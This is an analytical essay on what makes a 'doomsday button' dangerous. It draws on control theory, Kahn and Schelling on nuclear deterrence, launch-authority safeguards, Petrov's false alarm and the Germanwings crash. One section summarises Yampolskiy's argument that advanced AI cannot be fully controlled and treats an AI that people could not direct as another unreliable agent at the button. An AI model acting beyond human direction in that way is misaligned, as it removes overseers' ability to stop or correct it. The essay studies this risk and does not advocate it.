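Most of this list spells out the control and no-rescue premises. The assumption that the button works for anyone who presses it is easier to overlook. The agent's character matters because of this assumption, since a button that worked only for reliable people would be harmless no matter how many others could reach it.

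The story therefore needs both a device that always works and an agent whom nobody can stop. If a guard stood beside the madman and could always pull his hand away, the danger would be no greater than the chance that the guard failed. If nobody restrained him but the bomb was so rusty that it went off once in a thousand tries, the danger would also be small. With a bomb that unreliable, Torres's 500 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of pressing in a decade, would cause 0.005 explosions on average instead of five. The world's chance of surviving the decade would rise from 0.7 to 99.5 per cent, even though the people were as careless as before.

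Calling such a button "uncontrollable" is ambiguous, because the person pressing it has complete control over it and everyone else has none. An argument that doesn't distinguish between these perspectives can make a device seem out of control when the problem is that it does exactly what one person wants. Engineers and AI researchers also use "controllability" in at least three senses, and a system can be controllable in one sense but not another.

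### Reaching a state and staying out of one

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the standard engineering sense of controllability around 1960. A system is controllable in his sense if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman worked with equations for systems that change continuously, but the idea also applies to a machine with only a few states. For example, each pull of a ceiling fan's chain might move it from off to low, from low to high, or from high back to off, so two pulls at most will produce any setting. If the mechanism breaks so that pulling the chain at high does nothing, the fan is no longer controllable, because nobody can get it out of that state.

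A doomsday button is like the broken fan. One input destroys the world, and no input restores it. But a way to restore it would not be enough to make the button safe. Kalman's definition requires that the right inputs exist, regardless of who can supply them, so a button whose effects only the madman knew how to reverse would meet it. The definition also treats good and bad states alike, so a disabled bomb is less controllable than one that can be detonated.

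Safety more often means keeping a system out of certain states. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* studies systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving or a motor breaking down. In their model, a supervisor, which may be a person or a program, observes the events so far and decides which ones to permit next. It can't prevent every event. In a factory, for example, it can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down. It also can't make an event happen.

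Suppose we have decided which sequences of events are acceptable. Let *K* be the set of those sequences, and let *K̄* be the same set with all their beginnings added. Let *L*(*G*) be everything the machine *G* can physically do, and let Σ*u* be the events that nobody can block. *K̄*Σ*u* then contains every acceptable beginning followed by one unblockable event. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if

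*K̄*Σ*u* ∩ *L*(*G*) ⊆ *K̄*.

If acceptable behaviour can reach a point where an event that nobody can block could happen next, the result of that event must also be acceptable. FAU's *Controllable Sublanguages*, a reference page from a German university, states the same condition in terms of the controller, which must accept an unblockable event whenever the machine does.

If *K* is not empty, lies within what the machine can do and includes the beginnings of all its sequences, a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour in *K* if and only if this condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold, *K* still has a largest part that meets it, and keeping to that part is the least restrictive way to stay safe.

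Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, must always be able to get back to where they started, and should otherwise have as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its starting room first, and the supervisor then shuts the other one in. If the cat leaves first, it may roam the rest of the maze, but if the mouse does, it may visit only rooms from which it can get back. Locking both animals in permanently would also protect the mouse, but would restrict them more than necessary.

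### Locked, armed and fired

The condition has a harsher result for a weapon. Suppose a device has three states: locked, armed and fired. *Arming* takes it from locked to armed, *disarming* takes it back, and *pressing* takes it from armed to fired. Pressing does nothing while the device is locked. We want the device never to fire, so *K* contains every sequence without a press: doing nothing, arming, arming and then disarming, and so on.

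Suppose that a guard can refuse to arm the device but can't stop anybody from pressing the button once it is armed. Arming is acceptable by itself, but the condition fails because a press could follow, and the result would be unacceptable. Watching more closely or disarming quickly doesn't fix this, because the press could still come first. The only remedy is to remove every sequence in which the device becomes armed. That leaves only the sequence in which nothing happens, so nobody can ever use the device.

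If the guard can't prevent arming either, even doing nothing is unsafe, since someone could arm the device and then press. The largest controllable part of *K* is then empty, a case Ramadge and Wonham's theory allows for, and no supervisor can help. The owners would have to get rid of the device or redesign it. If the guard can block pressing, *K* satisfies the condition as it stands, and people can arm and disarm the device as often as they like. Whether to abolish the device, lock it permanently or put a guard at the button can therefore depend on which events somebody can block, even when the people are just as unreliable and the explosive is the same.

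The permanent lock follows only if every firing is unacceptable, but a quarry needs to fire its blasting charges. Suppose the manager can authorise one blast, after which any press of the button is acceptable. The guard then refuses to arm the charge until the manager has authorised the blast, so the quarry can use the charge even though nobody can block the press. Safety now depends on the manager, because even a perfect guard won't protect a worker who is still in the pit when the manager authorises the blast.

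The theory also contains no probabilities. A press with a one in a trillion chance counts as much as a certain one, because the question is whether a supervisor can *guarantee* acceptable behaviour. The result for the armed device therefore doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. To decide whether a permanent lock is worth its drawbacks, people still need to estimate how often somebody would press the button.

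### Directing something that makes its own decisions

In discussions of AI, controllability usually means people's ability to direct or stop an agent. Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist, argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He grants that some cases are easy, such as a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which is fully controllable because programmers can check its code.

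Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but Yampolskiy's argument starts from the claim that nobody at the time had proved or even rigorously argued that people could control a highly capable AI. He then concentrates on what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for that case would also cover the easier ones. He also holds that there is no partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake, so making AI safer isn't enough.

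Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought people should study the problem in detail before making such a claim. Yampolskiy agrees, and offers his paper as that kind of study.

The choice of the worst case also limits what the argument can show. If people could control the hardest kind of AI, they could presumably control easier kinds, but failing to control the hardest wouldn't mean they couldn't control the rest. Yampolskiy replies in effect that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, and that they will get only one chance at it. This assumes that they won't stop before building it. Later experiments with language models can measure how well particular safeguards work, but they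 can't settle a claim about every possible system.

Yampolskiy thinks a machine that followed orders precisely would be undesirable, because orders can conflict, human language is ambiguous, and some people give malevolent orders. In one of his examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car that took this literally might stop in the fast lane. The button is this kind of literal machine, and it is only as safe as the person who presses it. An AI that people could not direct would be dangerous in a different way, because it would be like another person standing at the button.

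### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In his book *On Thermonuclear War* and an article from the same year, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a weapon with most of the button's properties but no person to press it. Kahn (1960) supposes that the United States could spend 10 billion dollars to build a device that would destroy the earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, safe from attack, and a computer would monitor thousands of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. An enemy leader who ordered an attack would automatically die with his population. Anyone able to explode five bombs over the United States could therefore trigger the device, including someone who had never heard of it.

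Kahn says a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thinks the machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five. Nothing could be more frightening, and even the most simple-minded could understand what it does. An attacker could hardly destroy it before it went off, and no official could lose his nerve at the last moment, because none would be involved. The chance of an accident would still be too high to accept, but lower than for nuclear forces spread over many submarines, silos and aircraft. The machine would have few buttons and be simple enough for its designers to see where trouble might occur.

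Kahn rejects the Doomsday Machine because it is "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence fails, it kills too many people, and does so too automatically for anyone to step in. He then considers replacing the computer with a decision by the country's leaders. This would answer the complaint about automation but leave everyone else without control, and Kahn still finds the machine not controllable enough. He says that neither the United States nor its NATO allies would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world.

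Kahn cares about the number of deaths as well as the chance of failure. He says that the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed, partly because they think failure unlikely. A machine that would kill everyone on earth, then about 3 billion people, would have to be 15 times less likely to fail than a deterrent whose failure would kill 200 million for the expected number of deaths to be the same. A more reliable deterrent could therefore still be worse. Kahn thinks that if the choice were explicit, the West would seriously consider weapons that deterred less well but did less damage when they failed.

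Kahn also imagines a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviets would rush to publish a code of their own, and paragraph 1 of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Even if the Soviets accepted the American code, no wording could cover every case, and the first difference in interpretation would end the world. A machine that worked exactly as designed would still enforce any drafting errors in the code.

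Kahn had worried that some enthusiastic colonel would order a doomsday machine. In the excerpt from his book that Air Force Magazine printed in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, he says he was surprised at how unanimously people rejected the idea. The exception, which he found disquieting, was that more than a few scientists and engineers seemed attracted to it. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's work, reports a similar preference about less extreme weapons. Most people preferred a system that was vulnerable to a clever attack but secure against accidents to an invulnerable one with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war.

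Kahn did not believe that any nation would build a doomsday machine inadvertently. In *Omnicide*, Daniel Ellsberg, who helped to draft American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, argues that the United States and Russia both did. He says that smoke from hundreds of burning cities would block out sunlight and starve nearly everyone. The machine he describes is an entire system of people, electronics, plans, training and institutions, which might react to a false alarm. If he is right, a single button is a poor picture of the danger, because nobody in such a system needs to have intended or understood what the whole system can do, even though many of them answer to somebody.

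### A threat that leaves something to chance

Kahn thought a deterrent should be under human control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the same period that a threat may work because nobody fully controls it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if the person making the threat starts rocking the boat, so that it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, the threat becomes credible.

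Schelling's ideal device for this purpose is a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known chance of starting total war. Its owner shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he can't stop it. He never has to decide on war, so the Russians gain nothing by waiting for him to lose his nerve.

A small chance can be enough. Suppose that an opponent gains 1 by defying a threat if nothing happens, loses *X* if disaster follows, and gets zero by giving in. If the chance of disaster is *π*, defiance is worth

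(1 − *π*) − *πX*,

which is below zero when *π* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). If the disaster is 99 times as bad as the prize is good, any chance above 1 per cent should make the opponent give in.

A larger chance adds nothing to the threat's effect in this model, and it makes failure more costly. The opponent may never hear the threat, or may care less about disaster than the threatener thinks. Let *P* be the chance that the opponent defies the threat for some such reason. If the threatener gains 1 from success and loses *Y* in a disaster, the threat is worth

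(1 − *P*) − *PπY*.

With *P* at 5 per cent and *Y* at 99, threatening certain disaster is worth about −4, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 2 per cent chance of disaster is worth about 0.85.

Another drawback of the box is that its risk begins before the opponent has had time to comply. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of war would be about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. The risk therefore has to be small, and the opponent has to be able to end it soon. Schelling adds that if the opponent holds out and no war occurs, neither side should conclude that the risk was imaginary, any more than someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should conclude that it is safe.

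Schelling doesn't think governments need a box. Even an orderly government with fairly cool-headed leaders can't predict all its own decisions in a crisis, since they may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready, and what the official with delegated authority thinks. He compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. People standing on it may slip despite their best efforts, and they aren't sure how great the risk is. A government that moves down the slope frightens its opponent because both might fall.

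Some unreliability can therefore be useful to the person making the threat. Schelling's threat works because the risk falls if the opponent gives in, whereas a madman who might press the button at any moment, whatever others do, gives them no reason to change their behaviour. In the calculation, *Y* covers only the threatener's loss, although a total war would also kill people in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute. Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's remark that many people, perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants, do not feel that it is their quarrel "but feel it is their world". If both sides set such boxes going, each with a 1 per cent risk per week, the weekly risk nearly doubles, and both governments may refuse to give in first.

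### Relaxing the stipulations

Changing the device, while leaving Torres's 500 people as they are, shows how much of the danger comes from the button.

Suppose there is an hour's delay between the press and the explosion, during which somebody else can cancel it. If others catch nine presses out of ten, the expected number of explosions falls from five to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent. If they catch 99 out of 100, the chance of survival is 95 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, they would have to catch about 998 out of every 1,000. In the example of the locked device, the delay adds a state in which a timer is running. If a guard can block the step from that state to fired, arming no longer has to be forbidden, but if nobody can block it, the delay gives only an hour's warning.

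Delay can create dangers of its own. Kahn discusses the fear that a radar operator might mistake a flock of geese for bombers. He thinks commanders should respond to an ambiguous warning with temporary precautions, and wait for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. But the other side may mistake those precautions for preparations to attack, and respond with precautions that seem to confirm the original alarm. A button that acts instantly avoids this particular danger, because the other side has no time to misread it.

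If the device has only a *partial effect*, such as destroying one city, the 500 people would still be expected to press it about five times. But survivors could take away the other buttons after the first press. If they did so at once, the almost certain result would be the loss of a city rather than the end of the world. This is still ample reason for precautions, though it might not justify the same ones.

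However, as with Bostrom's easy nukes, more people would be willing to use a less destructive device, so the chance of a press would probably rise above 1 per cent. In Schelling's account of limited war, a government that would never choose all-out war may choose a small one, which then raises the risk of a large one in ways that neither side controls. Kahn feared that the owner of a doomsday machine would rely on it for protection while destroying two or three of an opponent's cities.

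The value of *reversibility* depends on who can reverse the effect. Kahn imagines a nation that starts cooling the earth by five degrees a year through a process that it can reverse but others can't. Since the damage is gradual, the nation can show that it is serious without committing suicide. Someone who had started the process by mistake would want to reverse it, so being able to would be a nearly complete remedy. A blackmailer would want to keep it going until others met the demands. If everyone could reverse it, the blackmail would fail, but a malicious person might then undo a repair just as easily.

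The benefit of a second person depends on how the two are matched. Suppose the 500 people form 250 fixed pairs, and a device fires only if both members of a pair press during the decade. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of pressing, each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of firing a device, and the world's chance of survival is about 98 per cent. If any two of the 500 can fire a device together, even with presses years apart, that chance is only 4 per cent. Real two-person rules therefore also have to limit who can act with whom, and when. They work less well if both people are responding to the same mistake. If half of each person's 1 per cent chance came from false alarms that fooled both members of a pair, the world's chance of survival with fixed pairs would fall from 98 per cent to about 28 per cent.

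## How real systems guard against unreliable people

Real nuclear weapons have many of the safeguards that the imagined button lacks, but most of them don't protect against the person with the authority to order a launch. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that in 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

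Hering had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and hoped to spend his career in the Air Force. He was willing to launch missiles on a lawful order, but had assumed a system of checks would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force took him off the course and told him the answer was beyond his "need to know". "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being," he replied, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). The Air Force discharged him in 1975. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later studied nuclear command for Congress, said decades later that no one had found an answer.

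### What the launch procedure checks

A launch order might be forged, unlawful, or issued by an unfit president. American procedure is very good at catching forged orders but much less good at catching unlawful ones, and it has no step for assessing the president's state of mind.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a president orders a nuclear launch. The president reads out a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which proves his identity to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. Officers there turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which they can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with sealed codes from a locked safe, and use further codes to unlock the missiles. A forger would have to get past all these checks, but the codes would still match if the president were drunk or deluded.

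The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Wellerstein (2020) finds that nearly every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to a single leader.

The law provides a partial check, because officers must refuse an unlawful order. But a crew in an underground capsule doesn't know why the president gave the order, so only senior officers at the command centres could judge whether it was lawful. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly, he would first want to know what was going on. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

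Officers have time for such questions when the president is the one who calls, but if they call him about incoming missiles, he may have less than ten minutes to decide. Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle he was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime. He saw much less protection against one who became erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

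Hering's question still has no official answer, but senior officials have twice improvised a check of their own. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to come to him or to the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the president's chief military adviser, made a similar request to officers near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that nobody was obliged to follow either instruction. In May 2026, during the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, again called on officials to guard against an unwise order from the president.

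### Always and never

Making launches harder for everyone would reduce the danger from a bad order but also make a good order harder to carry out. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the *always/never dilemma*, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise.

The "always" half of the dilemma comes from deterrence. In his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) argued that adversaries would have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis if they thought a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable. The "never" half comes from the damage that even one unintended explosion could do, especially if it set off a wider war. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

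President Eisenhower's solution favoured "always". In the 1950s, communications were so poor that a Soviet attack might have cut commanders off from him, so he authorised some of them in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 went further, calling for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country had attacked. President Johnson revised the orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance authority, partly because better warning and communications had made it less necessary. New technology can therefore ease the dilemma, though old systems may remain in use long after people recognise their risks.

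The president's sole authority began as a "never" measure. According to Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Truman introduced it to limit the power of his generals. In terms of the button, it took control from many people and left it with one. This greatly weakens the exposure premise, but it makes safety depend on one person's character and judgement, which troubled Hering.

### Locks, partners and screening

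Feaver divides safeguards into hardware (devices), software (rules) and "wetware" (people). The best-known device is the *permissive action link*, a lock that blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. Other devices prevent detonation unless sensors detect the physical changes of a real attack, such as a particular sequence of spin and altitude, so dropping a warhead won't set it off. The lock protects against thieves and rogue soldiers, and the sensors protect against accidents, but neither protects against an unreliable person who has the code.

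Some nuclear weapons went without locks for decades. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) warned that the US Navy had none on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers could physically launch them without permission. The navy finished fitting a coded control device in 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. China apparently had no such locks in 1991 either, but it kept warheads off its missiles, and a crew would have needed two hours to launch one, which would have given other people a chance to intervene.

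A lock also depends on how people manage the code. Blair claimed that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until the 1970s to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. True or not, the story illustrates what Feaver calls the "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior officials give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about.

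*Two-person rules* ensure that one person's malice, impulse or impairment isn't enough to cause a launch. Two officers in each missile capsule have to turn their keys at the same time, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. The rules work best when the partners are also reliable, so the armed forces screen the people involved.

The American screening scheme is the Personnel Reliability Program. It begins with a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and continues for as long as somebody has nuclear duties. Its standards apply off duty as well as on, as Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014), in *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, explain. From 1975 to 1990, the programme removed people from nuclear duties 66,133 times. Abrams gives these reasons:

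| Reason for removal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

The programme removed 4.3 per cent of its members in 1975 (5,128 of 119,625) and 2.9 per cent in 1990 (1,900 of 66,510). Abrams attributes the fall mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981.

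These figures are good evidence for the agent premise, because they show that thousands of people whom the armed forces had trusted with nuclear weapons later failed their standards. They are weaker evidence of how many unreliable people remained. Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were still in the nuclear forces at any one time, but 1,900 is the number the programme caught and removed. A high number of removals could result from a troubled workforce, thorough screening, or both.

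The Bangor submarine base in Washington State provides better evidence of what the programme missed. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a young marine with nuclear clearance shot himself in a guard tower there, and two submarine technicians who helped operate missile fire controls committed murders. People knew that one of the technicians drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. None of these men tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, and none could have launched a missile alone. The case shows that screening can fail badly without causing a catastrophe if other safeguards hold.

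Screening is also weakest in war, when it matters most. The programme's own rules described it as a peacetime measure that might be impractical in wartime. It doesn't cover the president either. The Constitution's 25th Amendment allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to suspend the powers of a president who can't do the job, but they could hardly rely on doing that within ten minutes.

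### How much a second person helps

Suppose that when there is no good reason to act, each person wrongly acts with a chance of 1 per cent. When there is good reason to act, each wrongly fails to do so with a chance of 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, requiring both of two people to act reduces the chance of a wrongful act to 0.01 per cent, as with the paired buttons. But now either person can prevent a justified act, so the chance of wrongly failing to act rises to

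1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent.

This is the always/never dilemma in numbers. A third person can help with both halves of it, if any two of the three are enough. A wrongful act then requires exactly two people to go wrong, or all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the chance of wrongly failing to act is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The table compares these rules with a few others.

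| Rule | Wrongly acts | Wrongly fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| All three of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Two of five | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The last rule resembles the one for American land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch them, even if the other three crews refuse. If each crew had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of at least two votes. This protects well against one rogue crew, but it mainly ensures that a few casualties, broken links or doubters can't block an order. Abrams reported in 1991 that any other capsule could send an "inhibit" command once a launch had been ordered, so a crew that wanted to stop the launch had to do more than refuse to turn its own keys.

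Now suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm that misleads everyone at once. The chance of a wrongful act rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 per cent when both of two people must act, and from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent when two of three must. The shared alarm accounts for about 91 per cent of that chance under the first rule and 77 per cent under the second. Requiring all three people to act would still leave the chance of a wrongful act at just over 0.1 per cent, because the third person would believe the alarm too. It would also raise the chance of wrongly failing to act to 14.3 per cent.

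A second source of information would help far more than another signature. American early warning combines infrared satellites with ground radars, which work on different physical principles. If the radars confirmed only one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms, and everyone waited for them, the contribution of false alarms would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent. But the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and a president might decide before then. This supports Feaver's view that the best reforms give the president and his advisers more time.

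The same arithmetic is relevant to proposals to stop a president from ordering a nuclear first strike alone. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve any first strike. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify that a first strike was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that a second official might be dead, unreachable or opposed, leaving the country unable to respond to an attack. An unelected official would also have a veto over an elected president, and a defense secretary whom the president chose may not be much of a check. The figure of 0.01 per cent assumes that two people fail independently, but people who share loyalties and briefings are more likely to fail together.

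The worry about an unreachable official is much weaker for a first strike, because the country isn't under attack and can usually wait. This is one reason both bills cover only first strikes. Knight-Boyle replies that people could disagree about whether an attack was imminent, and that the argument might cause confusion at the worst moment. That is a real drawback, but a rule could resolve doubtful cases in the president's favour and still stop an unprovoked strike when an attack clearly wasn't imminent.

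### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

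Petrov decided what to report to his superiors. He could not launch missiles, though people often say he had his finger on the button. Soviet leaders would have had to order any retaliation, and ground radars would have shown no missiles if anyone had waited for them. But if he had reported the alarm as genuine, the leaders would have had only a few minutes to think, at a very tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov made a catastrophe less likely, but nobody knows how likely it would otherwise have been.

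The alarm itself fits the model well. All five warnings came from the same satellites and had the same cause, so the last four added little evidence to the first. A committee of officers looking at the same screen would have had the same problem.

Petrov's response fits the model less well, because in the model a shared false alarm misleads everybody. Petrov doubted the satellite warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and distrusted a system that had only recently come into service. He later described his decision as a 50–50 guess. If each of two officers had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a shared alarm as false, the danger from that alarm would fall from 0.1 to 0.025 per cent, which is still more than the 0.01 per cent from their separate errors.

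Petrov's case can also support opposite conclusions about the system as a whole. An optimist can say that a trained officer caught an error, as he was supposed to, while a pessimist can say that a different officer might have believed the satellites. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", according to a paper from the Hudson Institute. Weiner (2023) notes that accounts of such incidents usually suggest that cooler heads tend to prevail, and sets out the alternative that coincidence prevented the disasters. One incident can't settle the matter, but it would help to know how often other duty officers rejected convincing false alarms in realistic drills.

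### The locked cockpit door

In the second case, a safeguard against one kind of agent helped another kind. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain knocked, shouted and tried to break down the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

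Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Crew members could open the door with an emergency code if the pilots passed out, but somebody in the cockpit could block the code for several minutes at a time, in case a hijacker had forced it out of a flight attendant. The designers faced an always/never dilemma, because the door had to open for the crew and stay shut for attackers. They let the person inside decide whether to block the code.

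A cockpit with two pilots does not follow a two-person rule, because either pilot can fly the aircraft alone. The safety comes from the other pilot's ability to notice something wrong and take over. The lock removed that ability as soon as the captain stepped out. In terms of the button thought experiment, the locks made the agent premise less likely to hold for passengers but made the no-rescue premise true for a pilot. This does not mean the locks were a mistake, and the French investigators did not recommend changing them, since a door that the captain could force open would also let in a hijacker.

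Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left, a flight attendant would typically come in, and could at least open the door. In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not improved safety, and that the extra coming and going kept the door open for longer. Airlines had to weigh the rare danger from someone inside the cockpit against the rare danger from someone outside it, and nobody had good figures for either.

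The investigators paid more attention to Lubitz's health. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither the doctor nor Lubitz told the airline. The investigators called for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for ways to reduce the financial loss that pilots face if they admit to being ill. European rules adopted in 2018 require that pilots have a psychological assessment before they start flying for an airline, and access to a support programme. These measures reflect a weakness of screening. If the penalty for being found unreliable is severe, people have more reason to hide the problem. The same weakness appears in Abrams's study, where some commanders preferred to tolerate drug use rather than lose people they needed.

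### Fisher's volunteer

Most of these safeguards try to keep the wrong person from acting. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor known for his work on negotiation, instead proposed changing what the president would have to do to launch nuclear weapons. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981, he suggested implanting a capsule containing the launch code next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president, carrying a butcher knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands before he could launch.

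Fisher worried that presidents would make the decision in abstract language, among officers who talked about plans and options. He wanted the president to look at someone and realise what an innocent death is. "Blood on the White House carpet," he wrote. The proposal adds an interlock between the president and the weapons that is physically easy to open but psychologically very hard to open. It leaves the president's character and legal authority, and the weapons' destructive power, unchanged.

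Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that "he might never push the button". Their objection reflects the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. If an enemy believed that the president would never push the button, the weapons would no longer deter anyone, and an attack might become more likely. Many readers also take the objection as a joke at the Pentagon's expense, since a president who can't bring himself to kill one person perhaps shouldn't kill millions.

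A more serious problem is that the volunteer would restrain the wrong presidents. A humane president might be unable to use the knife even if retaliation could save lives, while a cruel one might not hesitate. The volunteer would also do little to prevent misjudgement, because a president who sincerely believed that one death would save a hundred million people might feel obliged to go through with it. A false alarm could produce that belief. The proposal works best against detachment and impulse, the problems Fisher had in mind. As a thought experiment, it shows that how easy it feels to order a launch depends on how the procedure is designed.

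### When more guards make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security, and he identified three ways this might happen.

One is that a single failure can defeat all the guards together. The guard might be the thief, or might let the thief in. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, so protecting her from outsiders had given her killers their opportunity. For an illustration, suppose that a site has a 5 per cent chance per year of an outside attack, and that each guard independently fails to stop it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each guard has a one in a thousand chance per year of helping to steal the material, which the others can't prevent. With *n* guards, the annual chance of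 a theft is roughly

0.05 × 0.3^*n* + 0.001 × *n*.

The chance is 1.6 per cent with one guard, 0.65 per cent with two and 0.44 per cent with three. After that, extra guards add more danger than they remove. With ten guards the chance is about 1 per cent, worse than with two. Better screening raises the best number of guards. If only one guard in 100,000 were a thief, it would be worth hiring several more.

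Guards may also *shirk*, each assuming that the others are paying attention. Three distracted guards who each miss 70 per cent of intruders will together miss about 34 per cent, which is worse than a lone guard who misses 30 per cent. Finally, people may *overcompensate*, taking more risks because they feel well protected. A manager with a large guard force might agree to store dangerous material at a site that would otherwise seem too exposed.

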